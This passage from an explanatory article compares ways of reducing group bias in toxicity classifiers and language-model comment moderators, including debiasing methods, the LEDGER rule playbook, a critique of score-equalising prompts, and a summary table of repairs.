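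Elsafoury and colleagues tried a related method, SentDebias, on their three models. When they applied it after fine-tuning, most of the group gaps shrank, some to zero, but mainly because the classifiers were now close to guessing, with AUC down to about 0.5. When they applied it before fine-tuning, AUC hardly changed, but most of the gaps did not narrow consistently. INLP and LEACE are less crude than SentDebias and may do less damage, but INLP also left a large gender gap on the biographies task.

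### Repairs for language models used as moderators

A developer who prompts a general language model to moderate comments usually has no training data to balance and may not have access to the model's vectors, so the practical alternative is to change the instructions.

*Why Policy Prompts Are Not Enough*, from November 2026, describes a method called LEDGER that adds a "playbook" of rules to a site's written policy. A second language model drafts the rules from 240 to 480 labelled examples, concentrating on the mistakes the moderator makes with the policy alone. For each type of violation, the moderator checks the exceptions before the rules that define the violation. Each rule states when it does not apply, and must describe things like the speaker's intent or the target of a remark, not particular words.

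The moderator cites the rule it used for each decision, so the program can count how many old mistakes each rule fixes and how many correct decisions it spoils:

change in accuracy = (mistakes fixed − correct decisions spoiled) / number of examples

The method keeps the reliable rules, rewrites the ones that cause new errors, and drops the ones the moderator never uses. It also looks for playbooks that don't lower accuracy or raise false positives on posts about tracked groups beyond a set tolerance.

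This playbook cut both models' false positive rates on HateXplain posts about tracked groups by more than half, as described earlier. Across three datasets, one of them about unfair contract terms, it raised average F1 by 4.2 to 11.1 points. The rules also worked with models that weren't used to create them, which could be useful if, as Kath and colleagues warn, one dominant model comes to shape moderation norms around the world.

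LEDGER is based on decisions about whole posts, so it depends less on single words than a swap penalty does. But group false positives are now one of its targets, and the HateXplain test was small. The limit on false positives doesn't protect groups that nobody tracks, and the rule given in a model's output may not be what determined its decision.

Another recent method has a more basic problem. In *When to Invoke*, Ren, Luo and colleagues (2026) have a language model score the same sentence with different groups inserted. If the scores vary too much, they prompt it again for scores that differ by no more than 0.02. They then measure the same variation they told the model to limit, and find that nearly all of it has gone. With GPT-3.5 Turbo on one dataset, the variance between groups fell from 0.113 to 0.0001.

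This result follows almost directly from the prompt, which instructs the model to avoid identical scores by adjusting them in the repeating pattern −0.01, 0, +0.01. The variance of those three numbers is 0.000067, and 20 of the 21 results for GPT-3.5 Turbo lie between 0.000066 and 0.000074. The measure therefore mostly reflects whether the model followed that instruction. All the test sentences were hateful, and Ren and colleagues did not measure accuracy, so a model that cycled through 0.49, 0.50 and 0.51 whatever the sentence would have done just as well.

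A repaired model also needs to be tested on reworded comments. *Watching the AI Watchdogs* (2025) examined four commercial classifiers, including OpenAI's and Google's. It found problems with fairness and more serious problems with robustness, meaning that altering a text could change the result. Some of the alterations may have changed how harmful the text was, but a site shouldn't assume that a repair will still work when comments are reworded.

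### Choosing a repair

The best repair depends mainly on what causes the unfairness. Adding or reweighting examples makes sense when the training data has too few harmless comments, and better labels make sense when annotators misread a dialect. A penalty on listed words is reasonable if it is mild and the developer checks it on other words and on real comments. For a prompted language model, rules about whole comments look more promising than instructions to equalise scores. The results below come from different data and measures, so they don't show which repair works best overall.

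| Repair | What it changes | Cost | What remained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adding harmless texts (Dixon and colleagues) | Training examples | 4,620 new texts | 71% of the false positive equality difference |
| Weighting examples (Zhang and colleagues) | Influence of each example | AUC lower by 0.004 to 0.023 | 65% of the same difference on the Wikipedia data |
| Training on swapped copies (Elsafoury and colleagues) | Training examples | None in AUC | Little on swapped test comments; real comments not tested after the repair |
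| Correcting labels (Zhou and colleagues) | Labels on AAE tweets | Perhaps one in six changes wrong | 3.7 of 5.4 points between Black and white authors |
| Mild swap penalty (Garg and colleagues) | What training rewards | Little or none measured | 0.058 of a 0.084 gap in false positives |
| Strong swap penalty (Garg and colleagues) | What training rewards | Gap in missed abuse up from 0.082 to 0.112 | 0.041 of the same gap |
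| Strong importance penalty (Kennedy and colleagues) | What training rewards | More false alarms on Gab | 10% of harmless news articles flagged, down from 22% |
| SentDebias after fine-tuning (Elsafoury and colleagues) | Internal vectors | AUC close to guessing | Small gaps in a useless classifier |
| Learned rules (*Why Policy Prompts Are Not Enough*) | Instructions | 240 to 480 labelled examples | False positive rates of 17% and 26% on posts about tracked groups |
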